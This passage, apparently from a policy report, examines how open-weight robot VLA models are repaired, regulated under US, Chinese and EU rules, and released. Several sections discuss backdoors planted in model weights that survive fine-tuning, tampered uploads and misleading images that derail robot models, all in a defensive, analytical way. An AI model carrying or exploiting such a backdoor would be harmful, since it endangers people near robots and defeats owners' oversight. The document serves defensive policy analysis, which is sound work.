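| Open weights | Trains and releases a corrected model | Download it, repeat the fine-tuning and test the robot again |

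A publisher can remove a faulty model from its website, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Some laboratories will never hear about the problem, and others will knowingly keep the old model because an experiment depends on it, as users of GR00T N1.5 may have kept an old LeRobot server.

Fine-tuned copies are harder to repair. Suppose a laboratory has trained a VLA to pick up its own cups with its own arm. A corrected version of the original model does not include that training, so the laboratory has to repeat it, and it may no longer have the recordings. If the laboratory shared its copy, other people may have trained further versions from it. Developers could try to calculate the difference between the faulty and corrected models and apply it to each fine-tuned copy, but they would then have to show that this removed the fault without damaging what the copy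 had learned.

It is also hard to know whether retraining has repaired a model. When a programmer fixes a firmware flaw, a researcher can repeat the attack and read the changed lines. Retraining changes billions of weights, and the only practical check is to run the model many times. If a fault occurs in a share p of trials, the chance that it never appears in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 trials without it. At a minute each, those trials take five hours on a real robot, and they cover only one task, one camera position and one known cue.

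No number of clean trials can rule out a backdoor whose cue is unknown, and Zhou and colleagues found that further training does not reliably remove backdoors. It is often more practical for a laboratory to leave the weights alone and instead remove the object that acts as a cue, tighten the limits in the motor controllers, or stop using the model near people.

When a manufacturer abandons a robot with closed firmware, its owners may never get another update. Open weights have one advantage here, because anyone with enough data and computing power can retrain an abandoned model and publish the result. Users would then have to decide whether to trust the volunteer who did it.

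### Whether a faulty model can have a CVE

A CVE links a flaw to a product and a range of versions. This works for the code around a model, as the entries for LeRobot and GR00T show. It works less well for the weights, because a fine-tuned copy often has a new name, file and owner, so a list of affected versions would not identify it.

VicOne probably offers the closest thing to a reporting route for robot models. The company can assign CVEs, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that directly control physical behaviour, along with their perception and decision-making. A VLA fits that description, though the policy doesn't mention weights specifically. The policy also excludes products that their makers have clearly marked as end-of-life, which could leave out an old model that many laboratories' fine-tuned copies still depend on.

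Someone would also have to decide what counts as a flaw. A backdoor in a particular file is a reasonable candidate, since an attacker put it there and the original file doesn't have it. Misleading images are harder to classify, because Fu and colleagues' image had some effect on every family of models they tried. If every model with this kind of weakness received a CVE, users would learn very little from the entries. A useful entry would have to give the failure rates with and without the image, and the robot and camera used in the tests.

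To help people with fine-tuned copies, a record of a flaw would need to include a checksum of the faulty file and the names of any models known to be derived from it. A program that loads models could check each file against these records and warn the user. It would recognise exact copies immediately, but fine-tuned copies only if the laboratory had kept a record of which model they came from.

VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* argues that users also need to verify training data and weights, because patching individual flaws is not enough to protect a robot's AI. VicOne sells security, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the difficulties above also support it, since checking a model before release is more valuable when nobody can reliably repair it afterwards.

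Delaying disclosure also protects people less when the flaw is in open weights. A researcher who finds a firmware flaw usually waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can use that time to protect people. With faulty weights, the publisher can use the delay to warn known users and withdraw the file, but many copies will still be in use when it ends. If the researcher then publishes the exact cue that triggers the fault, it may keep working on those copies for years. It would be safer to publish which files are affected and how to test for the fault, and to share the cue privately with people who need it for that test. Because an image that misleads one model may also mislead related models, the researcher should contact their publishers too.

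## Laws and import rules for robots and open software

How Unitree handled security reports depended largely on its own goodwill. Governments are now making some of these decisions for manufacturers. The United States blocks new robots based on where they come from, China relies mostly on voluntary standards, and the EU sets security and safety duties for whoever sells a robot. These rules deal mainly with products on sale, so they don't fit freely released weights very well.

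### Which robots the United States now blocks

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves most electronic devices before they can be sold in the United States. On July 28, 2026, it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable national security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get a new FCC authorisation. According to the FCC's notice (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House made the finding and sent it to the FCC the day before, and the law then required the FCC to update the list.

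Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's guide to the FCC's decision, gives the definition of an advanced robotic device. The robot must be able to move around on the ground and operate at a distance from a person. It must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. Humanoids, four-legged robots and many warehouse robots meet this definition. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that many robot vacuums and lawn mowers do too. The definition excludes drones, cars, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It probably also excludes research arms bolted to a table, because they can't travel.

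Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) traces the definition of "foreign-produced" to the rules for government purchasing. A robot is foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The owner's nationality doesn't matter, so robots that an American company builds in Japan are foreign-produced.

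According to Morrison Foerster, the 65% test does not apply to ordinary off-the-shelf products. This exception could cover robots assembled in the United States with mostly foreign parts, but K&L Gates' account of the FCC's guidance does not include it.

The definition of control software includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or remotely, but publishing weights does not require FCC approval. Sidley notes that whether a robot is covered depends entirely on where its hardware comes from. An American-made robot can therefore run a Chinese VLA, and a Chinese robot is no easier to import if it uses an American one.

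### What owners of existing robots can still do

People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before the decision, according to the FCC's same-day fact sheet (2026). An American laboratory can therefore still buy an older Unitree model, with its known flaws, if the FCC had already authorised it. The decision doesn't restrict purchases by federal agencies.

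Companies can also import small batches of unauthorised prototypes for development and testing, as long as they don't sell them (Skadden, *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). But K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the research import allowance for foreign-produced robots from 4,000 units to 40.

The listing could have made robots already in use less secure. Rules from December 2025 bar manufacturers from making even minor changes to equipment on the Covered List, which would have included security patches. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that restriction on the day of the listing, so authorised robots can receive software and firmware updates, including fixes for vulnerabilities, until at least January 1, 2029. Consumer Reports warns that updates might stop after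 that date, though the government could extend the waiver, as it did for routers.

The waiver does not cover hardware, so it doesn't allow a fix for the flaw in the G1's radio remote, which Unitree said only its next generation of hardware could fix. If Unitree builds a safer successor abroad, American laboratories won't be able to buy it without an exemption, but they may still be able to buy the flawed G1.

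### The case for blocking by origin, and the objections

The agencies' two reasons were dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that someone could use networked robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. K&L Gates lists the three incidents the agencies cited: the Go1 remote-access service, UniPwn, and a vulnerability found in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including camera feeds, microphones and maps of people's homes.

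In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Robert Little said that the Unitree backdoor and reports of data going to China had shown how serious the problem was. He thought the government had acted against whole categories of robots because the Chinese state has authority over every company operating in China. There is a good technical argument for restricting whole categories. A laboratory can test only the firmware it has, and a manufacturer can install something different the next day, so passing a security test once gives little assurance to a buyer who doesn't trust the manufacturer.

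But the rule only partly follows that argument. It lets foreign manufacturers keep sending updates to robots already in American homes, and it blocks new robots from Germany and Japan. It doesn't require American robots to pass a security test. An American company could sell robots that all share the same secret key, while a foreign company couldn't sell new robots even if each had its own key. American robots can have serious flaws too, as Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 shows.

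The listing makes more sense as a way to build up American manufacturing. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, welcomed it on those grounds, though his company stands to gain from weaker competition. Georg Stieler, another adviser Demaitre interviewed, warned that researchers would lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones existed. He noted that years of restrictions on the Chinese drone maker DJI had not produced a competitive American maker of mass-market drones.

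Import restrictions on robots could leave fewer people able to test a new open vision-language-action (VLA) model on a humanoid. They could also reduce the number of laboratories that depend on one company's firmware, but only if those laboratories can afford another company's robots.

### Exemptions since July

A manufacturer can apply to the Department of War for a Conditional Approval, which takes a particular robot or class of robots off the list. Applications are due by January 1, 2028. The manufacturer must disclose its owners and a detailed parts list, and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

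FindLaw cites the technology reporter Sean Hollister, who criticized the application for having no questions about a product's security measures. The department must consider whether a robot is a security risk, and it could investigate those measures itself. But applicants don't have to submit a security test, so approval is weak evidence that a robot is hard to hack.

The FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots on September 9. According to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), they went to four Husqvarna lawn mowers.

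Intel instead requested a waiver from the FCC because it feared that its machines would stop receiving equipment updates, disrupting production in the United States (Hess (2026), *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). On October 22 the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting the supply of chips to Intel's customers (Reuters (2026), *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). This appears to be the waiver that the law firm Wiley describes in *Covered List Roundup* as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot. A university seeking a waiver for a modified humanoid would find it harder to argue that the national economy depends on the robot.

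Congress may add further restrictions. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) cites a section of the House defence bill aimed at humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

### China's security and humanoid standards

China has a national standard for the information security of service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless a law, contract or customer requires it. A buyer such as a university or hospital could make compliance a condition of purchase, which might give it more influence over a robot's security than complaining afterwards would.

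China's humanoid standards, described earlier, deal mostly with performance, so a humanoid could meet those targets and still accept commands from a stranger.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a security flaw in their network products to report it to the industry ministry within two days and arrange a repair. The rule appears to cover robots that connect to a network, which would mean that Unitree had to tell the Chinese government about flaws long before it told its customers. Security researchers outside China have criticised the rule because the government may learn of a flaw while it can still be exploited.

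### Security duties in the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software with a network or data connection, wherever the manufacturer is. Most of it takes effect on December 11, 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that sells a robot in the EU must assess its security risks and ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The robot must have secure default settings and access controls, and it may collect only the data it needs. The manufacturer must also have a vulnerability disclosure policy and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

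These duties would address many of the failures in the Unitree cases. They also cover remote services that a robot needs to work, so a manufacturer could not treat a cloud service that gives out keys to strangers as a separate product. Authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second report. The duty also covers robots sold before the rest of the Act takes effect.

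The reporting deadline starts to run only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack on someone's system without permission. UniPwn would not have triggered it, because Makris and Finisterre tested the flaw on their own robots. Since there are no confirmed attacks on these robots outside tests, the reporting rule might so far have produced no reports about them. From December 2027, the duty to repair vulnerabilities will matter more, because it doesn't depend on an attack.

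### Who is responsible for ROS

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts free open-source software if its developers don't make money from it. The Act sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but does not sell it as a manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy and a way to handle vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report actively exploited flaws if it is involved in development, but authorities cannot fine it.

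An organisation is a steward if it fits the Act's description, as the Act has no process for appointing one. The steward of ROS is almost certainly the Open Source Robotics Foundation, the non-profit that uses the name Open Robotics, because it maintains the project over the long term and companies use ROS in products they sell. Since 2024, companies have been able to fund and help govern the foundation's projects through the Open Source Robotics Alliance. The ROS 2 disclosure policy already meets some of the Act's requirements.

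The foundation isn't responsible for every package that runs on ROS. Individual volunteers who contribute code aren't stewards, and neither are the people whose Docker containers Shen and colleagues counted, unless an organisation provides sustained support for the package.

A robot maker can't pass its duties to the foundation either. It must choose open-source components carefully, and if it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainers and fix its own product. This could be expensive because long-term releases of ROS 2 receive five years of support. A robot that goes on sale two years into a release has three years of support left, so a manufacturer that owes customers five years of updates must either upgrade the robot to a newer release or maintain the old one itself.

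### How the AI Act and Machinery Regulation treat a VLA

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between models and the systems that use them. Its strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

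OpenVLA is close to the first threshold. Its language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, that training took about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², calculations. This is just under the threshold before counting the training on images and robot movements. But a VLA that outputs only movements probably fails the second part of the test anyway. A large world action model might pass it because it generates images of what the camera will see next.

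Under the EU AI Act, a publisher of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation required for other general-purpose models, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The publisher still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let people use, alter and share the model freely. A publisher whose licence bans military use could therefore lose the exemption.

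The Act also exempts open-source AI systems, but not if someone puts one on the market as a high-risk system. Under the Act's original test, AI in a robot was high-risk if it was a safety component and the product needed an outside safety assessment. Safety components include any part whose failure would endanger people, so a VLA might count because a wrong movement can injure someone. Whether the product needed an outside assessment depended on the Machinery Regulation.

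That regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and requires an outside assessment for machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot. A VLA that only decides how to pick up a cup does not perform a safety function if separate controls limit the robot's speed and force, so the manufacturer can usually do the assessment itself. Self-assessment would be much harder to justify if the manufacturer relied on the VLA to notice and avoid people. The physical limits described earlier therefore have a legal benefit as well as a practical one.

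EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. They also agreed to take machinery largely out of the AI Act's direct requirements and let the Commission add rules on AI to the Machinery Regulation instead. Most of a robot maker's future duties for a VLA will therefore probably come from machinery law. Until those rules exist, the maker must still cover the VLA in its general risk assessment. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

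### From a free download to a robot on sale in Europe

Suppose a university group trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model and publishes the weights free of charge under an open-source licence. A company downloads them, fine-tunes the model for a wheeled robot that clears cups from café tables, and begins selling the robot in the EU in January 2028.

| Who | Main duties | Where the duties stop |
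|---|---|---|
| University group | Probably none under the Cyber Resilience Act or Machinery Regulation; a copyright policy and data summary if the model counts as general-purpose | No duty to train a corrected model or warn people who downloaded the old one |
| Robot company | Safety and security assessments, care in choosing components, updates, reports of attacks | No agreed method for checking that the weights are free of backdoors |
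| Importer, if the company is outside the EU | Check that the manufacturer has done the required assessments and paperwork | Doesn't have to repeat the tests |
| Café owner | Workplace safety; possibly a manufacturer's duties after a major modification | Few duties under product law if the robot stays as sold |

The robot company carries most of the responsibility because it puts the robot on the market. It cannot excuse an unsafe robot by pointing out that the model was free. But the law does not specify what a company must do to choose a weights file carefully, and even a careful company could miss a backdoor.

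If the company does find a flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to protect its own customers and tell whoever maintains the model. The university group then has no clear duty to pass the warning on, and nobody else has to warn other users of a free component. A second company selling robots with the same weights might hear nothing until one of its own robots misbehaved.

The group's position would be less certain if it were a business. The Act can treat free software as commercial when its developer uses it to make money from something else. NVIDIA gives away GR00T and sells computers that run it, so an authority could argue that the release is commercial. NVIDIA could reply that the Act defines software as computer code and that model weights are numbers, not code. That reply would be much weaker for the example server that comes with the weights, which is code.

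New EU liability rules make a similar division for products sold after December 9, 2026. A person injured by the robot could seek compensation from the robot company even if the fault was in the free model. The university group would be exempt if it supplied the model outside any commercial activity.

The café owner may take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the robot by changing it. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens when a business makes a modification that the manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a hazard requiring new protective measures. Downloading a different VLA that swings the arm faster could be such a modification. A hobbyist who does the same to their own robot at home does not take on those duties.

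A laboratory that builds a robot for its own experiments mostly avoids these product rules, because it doesn't sell anything and the Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed for research and temporary laboratory use. Workplace safety law still protects the staff, but no outside body has to check the model or the robot before the laboratory switches it on.

The law protects people least when an anonymous user uploads a tampered copy of the weights. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, that person is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and a website does not become the seller of a file just by hosting it. Criminal law may apply if the police can identify the uploader. A company that sells robots with the tampered copy must fix them for its customers, but a laboratory that downloaded the copy for research has to discover the problem itself.

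## Choosing how to release an open-weight robot model

The law leaves most decisions about free model weights to the developers who trained them. The model cards that accompany the downloads record what these developers decided to publish and what they left to users.

### What developers have published since 2024

Li and colleagues call OpenVLA one of the first open-source VLAs. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions published its weights and training code in June 2024, along with its task success rates. People could report problems publicly on GitHub. Later releases added more documentation, but most kept this pattern.

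Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, released its π0 and π0.5 models in 2025. *openpi*, the guide to the download, calls the release an experiment and warns that π0 "may or may not work for you", because the company developed it for its own robots. The guide describes no safety tests and asks users to report problems as public GitHub issues. In February 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded no security policy for the code. Someone who found a flaw like the one in LeRobot's server would have had to find a private contact or disclose the flaw publicly.

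NVIDIA's documentation for its GR00T robot models has improved considerably. *GR00T-N1-2B*, the card for the first GR00T, describes the model in one sentence. By version N1.6, NVIDIA had a separate safety card, *Safety & Security*, which states that the company has not tested the model for critical uses that require functional safety, and that users must add their own safeguards. The N1.7 card has a link for reporting vulnerabilities. According to NVIDIA, the model's tests still measure success at tasks such as packing groceries, with people in the laboratory judging the real robots.

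On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA released a version of GR00T N1.7 that makes a Unitree G1 pick up an apple and put it down. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) reports that people wearing headsets steered a G1 through the task 402 times to produce the training data. NVIDIA then tested the model on a physical G1, but the model card doesn't give a success rate, a firmware version, or the distance people should keep from the robot.

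The apple model's licence is the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) published in April. It gives users a permanent, irrevocable right to run, alter and share the model, but no warranty. It doesn't forbid any particular use, though users must obey trade and sanctions laws. NVIDIA sets stricter terms for some riskier work, limiting *GR00T-H*, its model for surgical robots, to research and development.

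Users can't always tell which licence terms apply. hrayo712, in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, asked NVIDIA why GitHub described GR00T N1.7 as having the permissive Apache 2.0 licence when the model card listed NVIDIA's own. Hugging Face has labelled *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, its card for a converted copy of π0.5, with the licence for Google's Gemma models, but also states on the card that the model follows openpi's licence, which is Apache 2.0. Gemma's terms have restricted harmful uses, while Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict them, so a user could reasonably read the card as forbidding a use or as allowing it.

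| Release | Published | Terms | Tests described | Where to report a flaw | How corrections reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 2024 | Weights and training code | Llama 2's terms for the weights | Task success | Public GitHub issues | Users download a later model |
| π0 and π0.5, 2025 | Weights, training code and server | Apache 2.0, with a Gemma label on one copy | Task success | Public GitHub issues | Users download new code or weights |
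| SmolVLA, 2025 | Weights, training code and data | Apache 2.0 | Task success | Hugging Face's security contact | LeRobot updates for code, a new download for weights |
| GR00T N1.7, April 2026 | Weights, training code and server | NVIDIA's licence on the card, Apache 2.0 on GitHub | Task success | NVIDIA's reporting link | Security bulletins for code, a new download for weights |
| GR00T apple model for the G1, July 2026 | Weights | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | The apple task on a real G1 | NVIDIA's reporting link | A new download |
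| Gemini Robotics ER 2, July 2026 | Access through Google's servers | Google's terms of use | Task and safety tests | Google's bug-reporting programme | Google changes the hosted model |
| Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2, July 2026 | Access for selected partners | Agreements with partners | Task tests, with safety tests mostly of the reasoning model | Google's bug-reporting programme | Google supplies new versions to partners |

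GR00T 2, due in December, will be the next large test of these practices. NVIDIA had not announced a licence for it by November 18 (Maldonado, 2026, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*).

### What Google restricts, and what it still leaves to users

Google gives wider access to its robot planning model than to the models that produce movements. Anyone can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, which interprets scenes and plans tasks, through Google's servers. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the two models that produce movements are available only to early-access partners. One of them can run on the robot itself, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists its status as "trusted testers".

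Google has published more about safety than the developers of the open models in the table. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses to pass an unsafe task to a VLA and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

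These tests don't replace physical limits. An earlier Google DeepMind page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, said that stopping for people was not a guaranteed safety function in the previous generation of models, that Google had not tested those models on every robot, and that users were responsible for safe use. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends separate controllers on the robot to prevent collisions and limit force. A Google partner therefore has to do much of the same safety engineering as someone who downloads GR00T.

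### Four ways to give people access

With a full release, anyone can download the weights immediately. A staged release starts with a smaller model or a smaller group of users and expands if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse.

NVIDIA has changed GR00T's license terms in stages, and N1.7 was the first version it licensed for production use. That change removed a commercial barrier but did not depend on a safety test. Staged release improves safety only if the publisher uses the time between stages to find faults and is willing to stop the release.

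With access on request, people apply and the publisher decides who gets the weights. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA language model in 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. A leak is likely whenever hundreds of applicants receive the same weights, because only one of them has to share them.

Robotics developers have tried a lighter version. People must share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, another developer's model for putting an apple on a plate. The model's page mentions no check on what they plan to do with it. According to the page, the developer added the requirement to match the one for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, the vision-language model inside GR00T N1.7. A form like this won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives the developer a list of people to warn if the model turns out to be faulty.

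A company can also offer the model only as a hosted service and never give out the weights.

The table compares the three restricted options with a full release for the kinds of failure on record.

| Failure | Staged release | Access on request | Hosted service only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes over the robot through its middleware or firmware | No change | No change | No change, and the robot needs an internet connection |
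| The model server has a security flaw | Fewer users are exposed before the first repair | The publisher knows whom to warn | The company patches its own server, but the user's client may still have flaws |
| A stranger uploads a copy with a backdoor | Later, if the publisher finally releases the weights | Less likely until someone leaks the file | Prevented for this model, unless someone steals the weights |
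| An image in the scene misleads the model | Some time to test defences | Fewer people can study the exact model | An attacker can try an image made with a related open model |
| The owner uses the robot to hurt someone | Little change | The publisher can refuse people it suspects | The company can close the account, but the owner can control the robot another way |

None of these choices would have prevented the Unitree takeovers, which did not require a VLA, or the Black Hat test, in which Google already hosted the models.

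Restricting release would have helped more with the flaws in model servers. If Hugging Face had first tried LeRobot's server with twenty laboratories and asked one of them to attack it, the missing identity check would have been easy to find. It could still have published the model weights immediately, because publishers can release different components at different times and under different conditions.

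### The case for publishing the weights

Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking permission, as Li and colleagues did with three vision-language-action models. Google decides who can run a comparable test on Gemini's movement models. Even if it chooses good testers, it will leave out some people who would have had useful ideas.

Open weights also let a hospital or laboratory run the model locally, so it can keep its camera images in the building and go on using the model if the company that made it closes. Google's On-Device model also runs locally, but an early-access partner depends on Google to approve its robot and keep supplying the model. A company that has downloaded GR00T N1.7 has permission to use it indefinitely.

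Open release also lets people do research that the developer hadn't planned. Physical Intelligence estimates that one gaming graphics card with more than 22.5 gigabytes of memory is enough for a light form of fine-tuning. One developer trained a variant of NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7* to control a two-armed YAM robot, using recordings from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, without needing either organization to propose the project. In the variant's model card, the developer names the source of the recordings and warns that they cover only three kinds of task, which gives other users some idea of what the model will be bad at.

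Universities benefit most from access to a robot model's weights, because they have people who can improve the model but usually can't afford to train one from scratch.

### The case for holding them back

A publisher can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* has listed 3,704 downloads in a month, 41 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters, which are small files that modify a model. The fine-tuned versions and adapters listed are only those that people chose to share and label. NVIDIA generally can't withdraw the legal permission to use the copies either, because the apple model's licence is irrevocable except for users who start certain patent or copyright lawsuits.

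Fine-tuning also favours attackers. Users can train away a model's safeguards, yet Zhou and colleagues found that a backdoor planted before release can survive fine-tuning.

A fault can also affect many robots at once. If a hundred laboratories run the same weights on the same robot, one training mistake could make all their robots fail in the same situation. The risk is greater if laboratories adopt NVIDIA's reference humanoid, which was due on sale from Unitree in late 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research*.

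A company that restricts a model this year can still publish it next year, but it can't recall weights it has already released. This is the best argument for restriction, though it depends on the company learning something while it waits. If nobody outside the company tests the model during that year, the company will face the same decision with hardly any new evidence, and laboratories will have lost a year of research on the model.

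### What a VLA adds for someone who can already control a robot

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, a publisher has to compare the same person with and without the weights:

marginal risk = (chance of harm with the release − chance without it) × severity of the harm

Nobody has measured these chances for a VLA, but some comparisons are still fairly clear.

An open-weight model gives little new ability to someone who can already steer a robot by hand. People had made a G1 robot move an apple 402 times before NVIDIA's apple-moving model could do it. A person steering with a headset can also see when something unexpected happens and respond sensibly, which current models often fail to do. The model does save its user time, because they can leave the room or run several robots at once. The robot also doesn't need a live connection to an operator.

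A programmer without a VLA can write a script that repeats a fixed movement, which works as long as every object is where the programmer expected. A VLA can find a cup that somebody has moved, so it adds more to what the programmer can do in an untidy kitchen than at a workbench where everything has a marked place.

Many harmful uses don't need this flexibility. Ordinary remote control is enough to drive a robot into someone, film a room or carry a weapon. Nothing in the public accounts of armed Unitree robots suggests that the armies needed a VLA, and publishing one would have helped them little. A future model that could find and approach a person unaided would help more.

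Owners who can't program their robot or steer it well gain the most from an open VLA, but setting one up still takes skill. The user needs a suitable graphics card, has to connect the model to the robot's controls, and often has to collect demonstrations. A ready-made model for a common robot removes much of that work, so the apple model carries more marginal risk per user than a general model that isn't set up for any particular robot, even though it can do much less. The risk is still very small, because the apple model has only learned to move an apple.

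The comparison also depends on which other models people can use, and general-purpose AI models can now control robots directly. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120. But Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, far too slow to catch a falling cup. These models run on company servers, so the companies can refuse requests. An open VLA is faster, but its developer can't refuse requests once people have the weights.

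Comparing a release only with its closest rival can make every release look harmless. If ten companies each publish a model slightly better than the last, each adds very little, but the total change is large. A publisher should also compare its model with what was available two or three years earlier, so that it considers the cumulative change when deciding whether to publish.

### How more capable models change the decision

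Robot models are improving quickly. When NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that were new to the robot, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts without a demonstration, according to 易. Docca reports that the success rate rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Recording five demonstrations took less than three minutes.

The difference between 71% and 95% matters more than it may seem, because useful jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability s, the robot completes ten steps in a row with probability s¹⁰. If it can notice a failure and retry each step once, the probability rises to (1 − (1 − s)²)¹⁰.

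| Success at each step | Ten steps without a retry | Ten steps with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 71% | 3% | 42% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that failures do no damage. Neither assumption holds for real robots, which can drop a glass, for instance. But the pattern matches another NVIDIA result. When a separate reasoning model planned and checked the work, GR00T 2 assembled each of three kinds of toy successfully 97 or 98 times out of 100.

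The main advantage of a VLA over remote control is that it saves a person's attention, and this advantage becomes much larger as reliability improves. Someone using a robot that succeeds 3% of the time has to watch it constantly and might as well steer it, but they can leave it alone if it succeeds 98% of the time. This applies equally to someone cleaning a laboratory and someone planning to hurt people.

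The skills a user needs are also changing. GR00T 2 can learn some tasks from recordings of people. A robot trained this way laid and wetted filter paper in a laboratory funnel with 65% success, although nobody had steered it through that task. The robot still needed general training on how its own body moves. But once a publisher supplies that training for a popular robot, users may be able to teach it a new task without learning to control it.

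This weakens one argument for releasing today's narrow models, which is that they know only harmless tasks. A model card's list of tasks is less informative when a user can add another task in three minutes. Publishers will need to test what people, including those with no experience of robots, can teach the model.

The case for full release is much stronger for models that move a fixed arm through a few tasks. Release adds little risk, a wired stop button and some distance protect people well, and outside researchers find real faults. A model that can control a whole humanoid, learn from a video and work unattended needs more caution. Its publisher should give it to outside testers first and write down beforehand which results would delay a wider release. A few months of testing would be enough to learn something useful without holding up research for long.

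GR00T 2 already has some of those abilities. If it performs as well on walking humanoids as it did in NVIDIA's tests, a limited first stage would be worth the delay. NVIDIA instead planned to publish the weights about a month after announcing the model.

### A release plan for one humanoid model

Suppose a university laboratory with five members and one robot has fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 400 recordings so that a Unitree G1 can clear cups from a table. The laboratory wants to publish the weights. A full release is reasonable because the task is narrow and NVIDIA has already published a similar model for the same robot. The plan below is meant to help the laboratory release the weights carefully.

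In the table, "tried" means someone in robotics has used the measure, though not always for a model release. "Borrowed" means it is established for other software, and "untested" means it has no known trial with robot weights.

| When | Measure | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Run the task on a real G1 and count falls and collisions as well as successes | Accidents | Tried |
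| Before | Measure how long the robot takes to stop while the model is running | Accidents and attacks | Tried |
| Before | Invite outsiders to attack the example server and report privately | Server flaws | Borrowed |
| Before | Compare what beginners can do with and without the model | Misuse | Borrowed |
| Before | Test whether the model follows a harmful instruction when it can make the same movement safely | Misuse | Untested |
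| At release | Publish the weights only in safetensors format | Files that run code | Tried |
| At release | Sign the file | Altered copies | Borrowed |
| At release | Name the base model and the training data | Faults inherited from other people's models or data | Tried |
| At release | Make the server accept only local connections until the user sets a new password | Exposed servers | Borrowed |
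| At release | List the firmware tested, its known flaws and the distance people must keep | Robot takeover and accidents | Untested |
| At release | Ask for an email address before the download | Users who never hear of a fault | Tried |
| At release | Give a private address for reports and promise a reply within a set time | Unreported flaws | Tried |
| After | Send a warning with the checksum of any faulty file | Old copies still in use | Borrowed |
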